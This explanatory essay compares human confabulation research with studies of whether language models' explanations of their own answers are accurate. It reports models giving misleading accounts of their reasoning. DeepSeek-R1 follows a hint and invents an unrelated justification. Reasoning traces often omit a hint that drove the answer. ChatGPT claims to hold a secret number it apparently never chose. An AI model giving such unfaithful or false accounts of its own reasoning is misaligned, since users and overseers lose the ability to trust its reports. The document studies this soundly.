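# Self-explanations after the fact in humans and language models: how far both are confabulation

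## Explaining one's own behavior: the human finding and the language-model case

A self-explanation is a person's or model's own account of why or how it acted. People give them often, and usually no one checks them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give them, and users rely on them when deciding whether to trust an answer. Psychologists have known for about half a century that a sincere and sensible explanation can fail to identify what caused the behavior. Researchers have since found something that looks similar in language models.

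In one of several small studies that Nisbett and Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), an interviewer in a shop laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked passing shoppers which was the best quality. Shoppers as a group favored whatever lay on the right. A shopper who picked the pair on the far right, when asked to explain the choice, would praise its knit or sheerness.

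DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to write out its reasoning before it answers, received a multiple-choice medical question with a hint that pointed to option D. In its reasoning, it wrote that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports option B. It then answered D and told the user that people with diabetes produce more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on a catheter. That mechanism appeared nowhere in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, calls this a confabulated justification. Young found that when a model's visible answer left out the hint, it was more often a bare letter with no reasons.

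### The 1977 thesis

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgment, a choice or an inference. Sometimes they do not notice the stimulus, their own response to it, or the fact that they made an inference at all. When asked why they did something, they may not consult any memory of the process. Instead, they apply a causal theory, a general belief about what usually makes people act in a certain way, to judge whether a candidate cause would plausibly produce such a response. They name the cause if it seems plausible and deny that it had any influence if it does not. Their explanations are therefore right when the theory happens to fit the case.

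Nisbett and Wilson claimed that whatever access people have to their own thinking is not enough to make their reports reliable, even when they are asked seconds after responding. This is a little weaker than the often repeated claim that the two showed people could never observe their own thinking.

In the stocking study, 52 people chose among the four pairs, and they preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites a later account in which the shares were 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent from left to right, which is closer to three to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence choices through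 the smell of garments. They didn't know its cause but guessed that shoppers may hold off on the items they see first. They also conceded that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. A replication in 2006 had mixed results, so the study is better as an illustration of the thesis than as its main support.

Some causal theories are explicit rules ("I stopped because the light was changing"), while others come from the surrounding culture or from noticing which things tend to occur together. When people have no ready-made theory, they can improvise one from whatever seems to resemble the response. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, found the obvious answer, and then quickly checked that his six worst enemies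 were not in the room. On their account, he does better than a stranger only in that last check, which draws on private information.

The same account predicts when people will explain themselves correctly. Someone hit by a stranger will later say that he dislikes the stranger and give the right reason, because the blow was memorable and is an excellent reason for disliking someone. Professionals should explain their judgments accurately when their training spelled out the rules. A clinician who has learned that a high score on a certain scale indicates severe illness can accurately cite that score as a reason, but could have given the same reason before seeing the patient. Explanations should go wrong when the real cause seems too trivial to matter, such as an object's position on a table.

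Nisbett and Wilson contrasted these hidden processes with the contents of thought, such as current sensations, the focus of attention and plans, which they said people can access directly. The two are easy to confuse. An acquaintance of theirs, explaining how he had recalled his mother's maiden name, said that he first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. His answer gives an intermediate result but doesn't explain how the uncle's name came to mind.

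Critics generally accept that people have access to the contents of their thoughts, but dispute how far the thesis applies beyond that. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), for instance, argues that the stocking case tests whether people know what caused a decision process, not whether they can observe the process itself.

### What confabulation is

Psychologists and philosophers call the shopper's answer a confabulation. Clinicians use the word for much stranger cases. Hirstein, in his *Introduction* to the subject, imagines a man who says he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory, although he retired twenty years ago. He adds that the definition is still controversial. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, in a 2017 post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, sorts the definitions into those that treat confabulations as false beliefs and those that treat them as ill-grounded ones.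 Ill-groundedness is the better test for self-explanations, because a person with no evidence about the cause of a choice can still name the right cause by luck.

As a working definition, a confabulation is a sincere but ill-grounded account whose speaker is unaware that it does not rest on the real cause. Hirstein's definition in *Brain Fiction* adds that the speaker ought to know the claim is ill-grounded. That condition fits patients who claim abilities they have plainly lost, but it seems too strict for the shopper, who had no obvious way to detect a position effect.

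Confabulation differs from lying in that confabulators seem to believe the reasons they give, while a liar knows the real reason and gives another. Other evidence suggests that confabulation doesn't require an audience, though the shoppers may have been saving face in front of an interviewer. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) describes experiments in which people gave unfounded reasons even after Timothy Wilson and colleagues told them that no one would ever read what they wrote.

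Ordinary error also differs from confabulation. Someone who misreads a price tag and says "I bought it because it was cheap" is wrong about the price but right about the cause, since the price they thought they saw did influence them. Bortolotti (2017) points out in *Stranger than Fiction* that people who confabulate need not be wrong about which attitude they have. The shopper who confabulates really does prefer that pair, but gives the wrong explanation for the preference.

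Writers on AI also use "confabulation" much more broadly, for any fluent falsehood that a model produces, such as an invented court case. That falls outside the definition above because it is a false statement about the law, not an account of why the model did something. Even for self-explanations, the word carries assumptions that researchers dispute, because it is unclear what sincerity or awareness would mean in a language model. The DeepSeek-R1 case is hard to classify for this reason, since the argument for option B was already in the model's own text when it wrote its argument for D, while the shopper had nothing comparable to consult.

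### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer recalculates the list at every position, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation, and it represents the state of the computation at that point. The model uses the last layer's activation at the final position to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

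Each trip through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one new token. A sampling step picks that token at random in proportion to the probabilities or, at "temperature zero", takes the most likely one. The program then adds the token to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes. When tokens are picked at random, the same model can give the same answer twice and justify it differently each time.

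A language model's activations can carry an intermediate step that the model doesn't write down. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern associated with Texas became active inside the model before it answered "Austin", though it didn't write down that intermediate result. When the researchers replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

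When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, by running forward passes over the conversation, which now includes the question "why?", and sampling tokens. The standard design has no separate part for looking up an earlier computation and describing it. The ordinary layers might still do some of that work, but this has to be shown by experiment, because a fluent first-person reply doesn't prove it.

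### Three kinds of self-explanation

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Each token feeds into later forward passes, so the trace can help produce the answer. That makes it more like thinking aloud than like the shopper's reply to the interviewer. It is still generated text and, as Young stresses, not a direct readout of the model's computation. A trace can omit what influenced the answer. In Young's companion study *Lie to Me* (2026), the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent in one model to 89.9 percent in another.

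An after-the-fact explanation is one that somebody requests once the answer or choice exists, so it cannot have helped cause that answer or choice. The shopper's explanation is of this kind. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) makes the same distinction between explanations in the chain of thought and post-hoc ones, and notes that both can misdescribe how a model reached its decision. DeepSeek-R1's remarks about dilute urine fall somewhere between the two, because the model wrote them after its reasoning had ended but as part of the answer, before any user had asked for reasons.

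A general self-description is a claim about a tendency, such as "I weigh price most" or "I don't change a correct answer because someone pushes back". No single decision can confirm or refute it, so a researcher has to compare the claim with what the model does across many decisions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made such comparisons in *Strangers to Themselves* and concluded that a model's statements about its own behavior mostly reflect a theory of AI assistants in general. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, which is to explain their own behavior using a theory of how people in general behave.

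### Plausible, accurate and grounded

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a listener, whether or not it is true. It is accurate if it matches the factors or steps that produced the behavior. Many machine-learning papers use "faithful" to mean "accurate". For example, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning.

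Agarwal and colleagues argue that training pushes models toward plausible explanations. A model first learns to imitate a large amount of human writing, which is full of reasonable-sounding explanations. Developers then commonly adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses human raters prefer. Raters can judge whether an explanation is coherent, but they usually cannot see the model's activations, so they cannot reward an explanation for matching them. A model that adds two numbers by an unusual internal route can therefore satisfy almost anyone by describing the method schools teach.

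People have much the same problem, but for a different reason. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, speakers find their reasons by asking what would plausibly cause a response like theirs, and listeners judge those reasons by the same standard. The listener's agreement then adds very little evidence that the reasons are correct, because both people may simply share a causal theory.

A self-explanation can also be accurate for the wrong reason, such as a lucky guess or a good theory. It is grounded if it is accurate because the process it describes caused the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, lists accuracy and grounding as separate requirements. Grounding requires that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model calling itself "a transformer-based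 language model". The model may say this only because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

A person's explanation can also be accurate without being grounded. Suppose the four pairs of stockings had really differed, and a shopper chose the sheerest pair because it was the sheerest, and said so. That explanation would be accurate, but it would not be grounded if the shopper would also have credited sheerness after choosing by position, as the people in the 1977 study apparently did. A grounded explanation would sound the same, so to tell them apart, someone has to change the cause and see whether the explanation changes with it.

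## How researchers establish whether a self-explanation is true

If a hint caused an answer, the answer would have been different without the hint. Philosophers call this a counterfactual claim because it concerns something that did not happen. A shopper who says "I chose these for the knit" also implies a counterfactual claim, that she would have chosen another pair if the knit had been worse. To check her explanation, researchers have to find out whether she would have.

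Testing what caused one person's choice is close to impossible, because she can make the choice only once with a fresh mind. If she chooses between pairs of stockings, for example, and the interviewer shuffles them and asks again, she may remember her first choice, try to be consistent or guess what the study is about. Psychologists therefore randomly assign people to groups that see a situation with or without some feature, and treat a reliable difference in the groups' responses as the effect of that feature. A feature that experimenters add because they know or expect it to change responses is called a planted cue.

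### Group effects and individual causes

A difference between groups shows that the cue changed some people's answers, but it doesn't show whose answers changed. Trafimow (2014), in *The mean as a multilevel issue*, makes the general point that a group's average may not match any member's score. So a participant who denies that the cue influenced her may be mistaken, or she may be one of the people it didn't influence.

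In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Smith and Miller objected that the pair had defined causes in a way that put them out of participants' reach. Someone who has seen only one version of a situation lacks the comparison that reveals the effect, and even the experimenter has to compare the groups to find it. Nihm's *Self-reports on mental processes* satirized the approach as varying something between groups, asking each person to name it, and concluding when they fail that people do not understand their own behavior.

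Smith and Miller also reanalyzed an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Participants had read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Nisbett and Bellows had compared group averages, but Smith and Miller matched each participant's report with her own ratings. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) describes the resulting correlations as small but significant, with people who called a detail influential tending to give above-average ratings. This is weak evidence of individual self-knowledge, since a participant who remembered giving a high rating could have worked out afterwards which details must have helped.

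Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that "life itself has a between design". People meet a warm instructor or a cold one, never two identical instructors who differ only in warmth. A participant who sees both versions in an experiment can also infer the influence by watching her own behavior, as an outsider would. This explains well why people might misjudge influences in daily life, but it doesn't answer the objection that a group average cannot show whether a particular person's report is wrong.

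Researchers can check one person's self-explanation by having that person make repeated judgments. In a 1980 study that MacCoun describes, Peter White had each participant rate 32 fictitious people based on four pieces of information about each. Because the information varied, White could estimate how much each kind of detail affected a participant's judgments and compare that with the participant's own report. People who reported right after each judgment were more accurate on some traits than people who reported a week later. This difference disappeared when White averaged across participants instead of analyzing each one separately.

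Group comparisons can also make a minor influence look like the main one. *The perspectival shift*, a 2014 article on unconscious processing, points out that experimenters design these comparisons to isolate the effect of one factor from individual differences, which may include the major influences on each person's choice. A participant who cites one of those influences and doesn't mention the cue may have given her most important reason. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that this could be true of many of their own participants.

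### What changes with a language model

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times, with and without a cue such as a hint, because it won't remember the question if each conversation starts without access to earlier ones. This gives them a baseline for each question. Suppose a hint toward answer X raises the share of X answers from 2 to 95 percent on a chemistry question, and from 80 to 85 percent on a history question. If the model answered X after seeing the hint and didn't mention it, the explanation would nearly always leave out a cause of the answer in the chemistry case, but seldom in the history case. A psychologist who gets only one answer from each person can't make that distinction.

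Researchers can also examine and change the model's internal states. Šekrst and Geld stress that a diagram of which internal features feed into which is only a hypothesis until somebody changes a feature and the output changes as predicted. Replacing the "Texas" pattern with "California" was such a test. But each diagram takes a lot of human work. Its features also come from a substitute model trained to imitate the original, so even a successful test leaves some doubt about whether the original works the same way. Many tests of self-explanations therefore use only inputs and outputs.

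### A fair mention rate

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times, and 22 answers name option X. The researcher then adds the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is X" as a cue and asks another 100 times. This time 87 answers name X, and 26 of them come with an explanation that mentions the professor. The raw mention rate is about 30 percent, and the other 61 explanations seem inaccurate.

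However, about 22 of the 87 answers would have been X anyway. If the cue never pushed an answer away from X, it made the difference in the other 65:

87 − 22 = 65, and 65 / 87 ≈ 75 percent

An explainer that mentioned the professor exactly when the professor made the difference would therefore have a raw mention rate of 75 percent, not 100. A fairer rate divides the mentions by the number of answers that depended on the cue:

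fair mention rate = mentions / (X answers with the cue − X answers without it) = 26 / 65 = 40 percent

Even 40 percent is an upper limit, because it assumes that all 26 explanations that mentioned the cue went with answers that depended on it. At the other extreme, if 22 of those answers would have been X anyway, only 4 of the 65 answers that depended on the cue came with a mention of it, or 6 percent. The true rate is between 6 and 40 percent, and at least 39 of the 61 explanations that didn't mention the cue left out a real cause. If the cue also steered the model away from X in some runs, more than 65 answers depended on it and the upper limit is below 40 percent.

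Nisbett and Wilson made a similar correction in 1977. Their students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended word (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 percent. For each word, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the pair had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 percent. A result above 100 percent means that more students reported an influence than the pair had probably affected, so a high rate of reported influence doesn't prove self-knowledge either.

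The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from the stocking study. If position had no effect, about 25 percent of the shoppers should have chosen each of the four identical pairs. In the later account of the study, 40 percent chose the rightmost pair, so position may have decided the choice for only 15 of every 40 people who picked it. The other 25 could have been right to deny its influence, though they would still have been wrong to say that the knit was better.

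### Random sampling, several causes and imprecise edits

If a model picks its tokens at random, there may be no fact about whether a particular answer would have been X without the cue. The researcher can establish only that the cue raised the chance of X from 22 to 87 percent. The most accurate explanation would then be "the professor's opinion made this answer much more likely". Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but can hide an influence. If a hint raises the chance of X from 22 to 45 percent while Y stays at 50, the model answers Y with or without the hint, so the hint seems to have had no effect.

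The counterfactual test can also fail when an answer has several sufficient causes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the square root of 144. The model may both remember that 12 × 12 = 144 and calculate the root. If researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning trace, it still answers 12 because it can get there by the other route. Removing either route alone doesn't change the answer, so a researcher using a simple test would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to it.

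Researchers can test whether a factor is sufficient as well as whether it is necessary. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes both tests for any step that an explanation presents as decisive. Deleting the step should lower the model's confidence, and supplying only that step should roughly restore the answer.

Causes can also form a chain. Bortolotti suggests that the position of the stockings may have made one pair look brighter to some shoppers. If so, "I chose it because it looked brighter" would be accurate and would leave out only why it looked brighter.

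Finally, an edit can change more than the researcher intended. Barez and colleagues note that deleting a sentence from a reasoning trace can produce text the model would never have written. If the answer then changes, the odd text may be responsible rather than the missing sentence. Image edits have the same problem, since software that erases a dog from a photograph may also alter the grass. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a control in which the software rebuilds the picture without removing anything. People checked 141 of the paper's examples by hand and judged 87.9 percent of the edits and their descriptions correct. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) measures how much each picture changes inside and outside the target area.

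### Four ways to fail

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, even if it doesn't list every internal computation. An explanation can fail to be faithful in four ways, which require different evidence.

A self-explanation can omit a cause. Planting a cue is a good way to expose omissions, because the researcher knows that the cue had an effect. But this doesn't test for other causes, so a model that always acknowledges a planted hint may still leave out something else that influenced it.

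To test whether a self-explanation names the real cause, researchers change the factor that the explainer cited and see whether the answer changes. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Afterwards, 55 percent of them said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect.

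A self-explanation can describe the wrong procedure. If a model adds 36 and 59 by one method and describes another, testing it on other numbers won't expose the error, because both methods give correct sums. Researchers have to trace the computation the model performed.

A self-explanation can also be correct only because the explainer applied a general theory of what causes such behavior, without any access to the actual cause. To detect this, researchers look for cases where the usual theory points to the wrong cause, or they ask whether an outsider with the same public evidence would explain the behavior equally well. They also need to say in advance what the theory predicts. Smith and Miller complained that Nisbett and Wilson's thesis could not be falsified. MacCoun explains that this was because wrong reports counted as evidence for the thesis, and correct ones did too, as lucky matches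 between theory and fact.

### Why agreement with itself is not enough

An easier approach is to check whether a model's explanation agrees with its own later behavior. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate this check with a résumé. A model is asked whether the candidate is a good fit for a senior software job and answers no. The researchers ask it for a minimal edit that would change its answer to yes, and it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. They then show it the edited résumé in a new conversation, so that the earlier request cannot influence its answer. If it answers yes, they count the explanation as faithful. For the models of that time, results varied so much by model, task and type of explanation that Madsen and colleagues advised against trusting self-explanations in general.

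When the answer flips, the researchers know that the edit was enough to change it, but not whether the biology degree was the reason for the original "no". The model might have rejected the candidate over a gap in employment that a computer science degree outweighs. Madsen and colleagues also accept that a model could pass the check without self-knowledge, by reproducing human behavior well enough both when it judges résumés and when it edits them. A failed check is even less informative, because a differently worded request might have produced an edit that changed the answer.

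Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the edits models proposed did not always change the models' answers, so they sampled several edits and kept those that did. This gives users a working example of what would change the answer, but much of the success comes from the filtering rather than the model's self-knowledge.

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that the tests then in use measured only self-consistency, which is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. A model might produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. They ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed from test to test. Their own measure compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much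 it contributes to the explanation. It gets closer to the model's processing, but they still class it as a measure of self-consistency.

These checks remain common. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) still scores an explanation as faithful if the edit it proposes changes the model's answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a variant in which the model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, then reads the new version before answering again. If the answer changes, this shows that an explanation can influence the model when it reads one, but not why the model gave its first answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) sets a stricter test for models that write down intermediate steps before deciding. A model could use a shortcut to reach a decision that agrees with its steps, so researchers also alter the steps and check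 whether the decision changes accordingly.

According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), no measure can serve as a gold standard while the model's real reasoning is unknown. Comparing a measure with an outside criterion can at least reveal a bad one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared several automatic measures with how openly two models acknowledged hints, and one measure ranked the models in the opposite order.

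Researchers therefore try to create situations where they already know part of the truth. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) argue in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that the debate over Nisbett and Wilson stalled partly because nobody could say what a genuine report looked like, so they couldn't compare a suspect report with one. They asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked for reasons. A person who then explains why she chose the face in front of her cannot be describing her real choice. The table compares this design with the others in use.

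| Design | With people | With models | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a cue | Random groups see a situation with or without it | The same prompt runs many times with and without it | How much the cue changed the answers; for models, question by question |
| Swap the choice | The experimenter hands over the rejected option | The researcher replaces the model's earlier answer | That the reasons cannot describe the real choice |
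| Use a known mechanism | Patients with disconnected brain halves receive an instruction on one side | Researchers trace a sum through the layers | What set off the action, or which procedure produced the answer |
| Measure or instill preferences | Many judgments reveal how much each factor counts | Training gives the model preferences that researchers have chosen | How well a general self-description fits many decisions |
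| Compare with an observer | Outsiders guess the influences from a description | Another model predicts the behavior | Whether the explainer knows more than an outsider |
| Change an internal state | Rarely possible | Researchers replace or add an activation | Whether the state affects the answer or the report |
| Check self-consistency | Seldom possible with a fresh mind | The model answers again after an edit it proposed | Whether the explanation predicts later answers, but not why the first one occurred |

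## What a later explanation can draw on

A self-explanation is grounded only if some trace of the original process still exists when someone asks for it, and the explainer can put that trace into words. People and language models can also draw on other material, such as a record of what they said and general beliefs about behavior. With enough of it, either can give a convincing explanation without using any trace of the process.

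### A person's sources

Someone who has just multiplied 17 by 6 in her head can usually say how she did it: ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, so the answer is 102. She had these thoughts one at a time and still remembers them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) accept that this kind of introspection is genuine, but think it works mainly for slow, serial computations. If asked how she got from "seven sixes" to 42, she can only say that she knew it.

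People can also observe their own behavior. Someone who has looked at her phone ten times during a film may conclude that the film bored her. She may well be right, but the person in the next seat could have concluded the same thing by watching her.

When memory and observation are not enough, people can rely on a causal theory, as the shoppers in the stocking study apparently did. Most everyday explanations probably combine all three, and a speaker may not know which parts she remembered and which she inferred.

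### A model's sources

A model's most obvious source is the transcript. At every turn, the chat program gives the model the whole conversation again, along with any developer instructions that the user doesn't see. This is a better record than a person has of her own behavior, because it contains every word. If the model wrote out its reasoning and the program kept it, the model can quote that too.

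Its second, less visible source is a set of stored numbers calculated from the earlier text. At each position, each layer uses the activation to calculate two more lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, an operation called attention compares the new position with the earlier keys to work out which positions are relevant, then mixes their values into the new activation. Later text doesn't change the earlier keys and values, so the program stores them instead of recalculating them.

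Keys and values can carry results that the model never wrote down. In the Dallas example, they depend on the activation that held the "Texas" pattern, so a later position might be able to retrieve "Texas" from them. But each layer can retrieve only what the layers below it had computed at the earlier position. Only the top layers can therefore retrieve a result that formed near the top of the stack, which leaves few layers to use it.

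A model can also redo the computation. If a user asks why it said "Austin", it can work through the Dallas question again, arrive at Texas and report that step. The report will often be right, because the same model is solving the same problem. But the text now includes the answer and a request to justify it, so the second attempt may produce reasons that the first didn't use.

Finally, a model can draw on general knowledge in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed during a conversation. This knowledge includes a great deal about how people add, choose and argue, and some information about how language models work. It is the model's counterpart to a person's causal theories. Because it is the same in every conversation, it contains nothing about what happened in the conversation being explained.

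Random sampling affects a model's later computation only through the token that the program emits, as Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*. Suppose a model gives "Rome" and "Milan" equal probability and the program happens to pick "Rome". A later explanation can draw on the fact that the model said "Rome", and perhaps on the fact that "Milan" was just as likely, but there was no further reason for the choice.

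### What survives when the conversation changes

When a user returns to a chat after a week, the program has probably deleted the stored keys and values and kept only the text. But Kocakir and Ugurdag note that keys and values are a deterministic function of the tokens and the weights, so the same model can recompute them from the full text. A person has no such way to restore the thoughts she had last week. If the company has since replaced the model, however, the new model will compute its own keys and values, which reflect how it reads the old answer, not how the old model produced it.

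Editing the transcript does more damage. Suppose a model answers B and someone changes the answer in the text to C. The keys and values for the question stay the same, so the model may still detect that it had been about to answer B, but those from the edited word onward now reflect C. If the model overlooks the mismatch, it can defend C with much the same material as if it had chosen C.

Many systems also let a model write hidden reasoning before its visible answer. Kocakir and Ugurdag found that systems differ in whether they keep this reasoning. OpenAI's guidance describes conversations in which the program discards it after each turn, and the interface for earlier Claude models removed it too, while newer Claude models keep it by default. When a program discards the reasoning, its keys and values are also lost. The keys and values of the visible answer change as well, because the model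 has to recompute them without the reasoning in view. If a user asks "why?" on the next turn, the longest part of the process that produced the answer may no longer be available to the model.

| Source | Reload the full text | Edit an answer | Remove hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Survives | Shows the new answer | Only the visible part survives |
| Keys and values | The same model can recompute them | Those before the edit survive; later ones reflect the new answer | Those of the reasoning disappear and those of the answer change |
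| Fresh run | Possible | Possible, with the new answer in view | Possible, without the earlier steps |
| Knowledge in the weights | Survives if the model is the same | Survives | Survives |

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model can use stored keys and values to report on an earlier state. The researchers used concept injection, adding a concept's activation pattern to a Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The text was the same either way, so the model could detect the injection only through its stored keys and values. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but from 0.8 to 39.9 percent when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states.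 Reloading the conversation from text would presumably remove any trace of the injection, since the model would recompute its keys and values without the added pattern.

### Is an explanation just another run?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanations are not really explanations. When a user asks for one, the program just runs the model again. A true account of the mechanism would refer to the activations, parameters or training data that produced the answer. If the model cannot access that information while writing the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it.

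Sarkar adds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but that the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism that produced it. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. He suggests that before chatbots offer arguments for and against an answer, they should say that they cannot explain their own behavior.

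One of his examples shows why another run can be a poor check on the first. Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. This confirmation added very little because it came from the same weights as the original claim. The claim was about the law, but a similar problem arises when a model explains itself.

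Sarkar's argument depends on its "if" condition, which mostly holds for training data and parameters, because no step of a forward pass looks up which documents shaped a weight. The condition doesn't hold for activations. Later text cannot alter the activations at earlier positions, so as long as the text is complete, the run that produces the explanation contains the run that produced the answer. The earlier activations are either stored or recomputed, and the new positions added at the end can retrieve parts of them. Sarkar is right that an explanation is another execution of the model, but that doesn't mean it is cut off from the earlier one.

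That makes access possible but doesn't guarantee it. A model retrieves what training has made useful to retrieve, and training has mostly rewarded explanations that people find plausible. Even if a model retrieves the "Texas" pattern, this shows only that the pattern was present, not that it made a difference. Establishing that would require information about what would have happened without "Texas", which a single run may not reveal.

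Sarkar's standard is also stricter than the one people apply to each other. He notes that human explanations of behavior rarely mention neurons and still serve their purpose. Similarly, "I answered D because of the hint" would be accurate without mentioning activations. The model can read the hint in the transcript, so when its explanation omits the hint, the inaccuracy doesn't come from a lack of information about the hint itself.

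### Explaining a choice that never happened

Sometimes there is nothing to retrieve. In the game Bulls and Cows, one player secretly picks a number and the other tries to guess it, learning after each guess how many digits are right and how many are in the right place. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games in which ChatGPT's voice mode was supposed to pick a five-digit number. It said each time that it had, but its answers contradicted each other in all five games, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end of each game, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said it had forgotten the number.

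A person would have remembered the number, but the voice assistant may never have had one. It could not write a number into the visible conversation without revealing it, and OpenAI doesn't document whether the product keeps hidden reasoning between turns.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) isolated the problem in two models with public weights, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. Each model was told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Later it had to say which option it had chosen. Every run had the same text up to "DONE", and therefore the same internal state. If one run later reports option 3 and another reports option 7, that difference cannot have existed when the model supposedly made its choice. The answers were spread across the ten options, so the models were not simply reporting one fixed favorite in every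 run.

In a comparison condition, Shkolnikov told the model in its instructions that its secret choice was option 8, and when asked, it gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. When he asked instead for the number listed under the option, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. He also let a model pick an option by random sampling and put the result into the conversation. Its later answers matched that pick about 99 percent of the time.

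The models' reasons followed the same pattern. Once a choice was in the text, a model would give a reason for it when asked why it had made that choice. When the instructions had supplied a reason along with the choice, such as that the option was even-numbered, the model repeated that reason. Shkolnikov concludes that a later explanation can rationalize a choice without having had any part in it. In the condition without a stored choice, the explanation almost certainly had no part in the choice, because the model did not choose a particular option until it reported one.

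These experiments show that a confident report of an earlier choice doesn't prove that the choice took place. They are less informative about ordinary explanations, because when a model answers a medical question, a computation does lead from the question to the answer, and a later report could describe it. But the comparison condition doesn't show that models can describe that computation, since option 8 was written in the text.

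A model that answers consistently in a number-guessing game might still have no secret number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has no number but always gives an answer compatible with its earlier ones. The guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a real number. If a model played this way, its final "my number was 48,213" would be true only because its earlier answers had ruled out every other number.

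### What a model is ready to put into words

If keys and values carry traces of earlier computation, a model may be able to talk about only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such traces in Anthropic's Claude models using a method called the Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

The lens starts from a small change to an activation in some middle layer. That change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's activation, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that describes this effect for very small changes. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand varied prompts:

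J = average of (change in last-layer activation / change in middle-layer activation)

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, a matrix W that turns the last layer's activation into a score for each token:

token probabilities = softmax(W × normalize(J × h))

Here "normalize" rescales the list of numbers, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. In a single prompt, almost anything might happen to push the model toward a word, but averaging over many prompts picks out patterns that generally prepare the model to say it. Each word has one such pattern, and Gurnee and colleagues call the set of sparse combinations of these patterns the J-space.

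When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer, and replacing that pattern with "rugby" changed the answer to "rugby".

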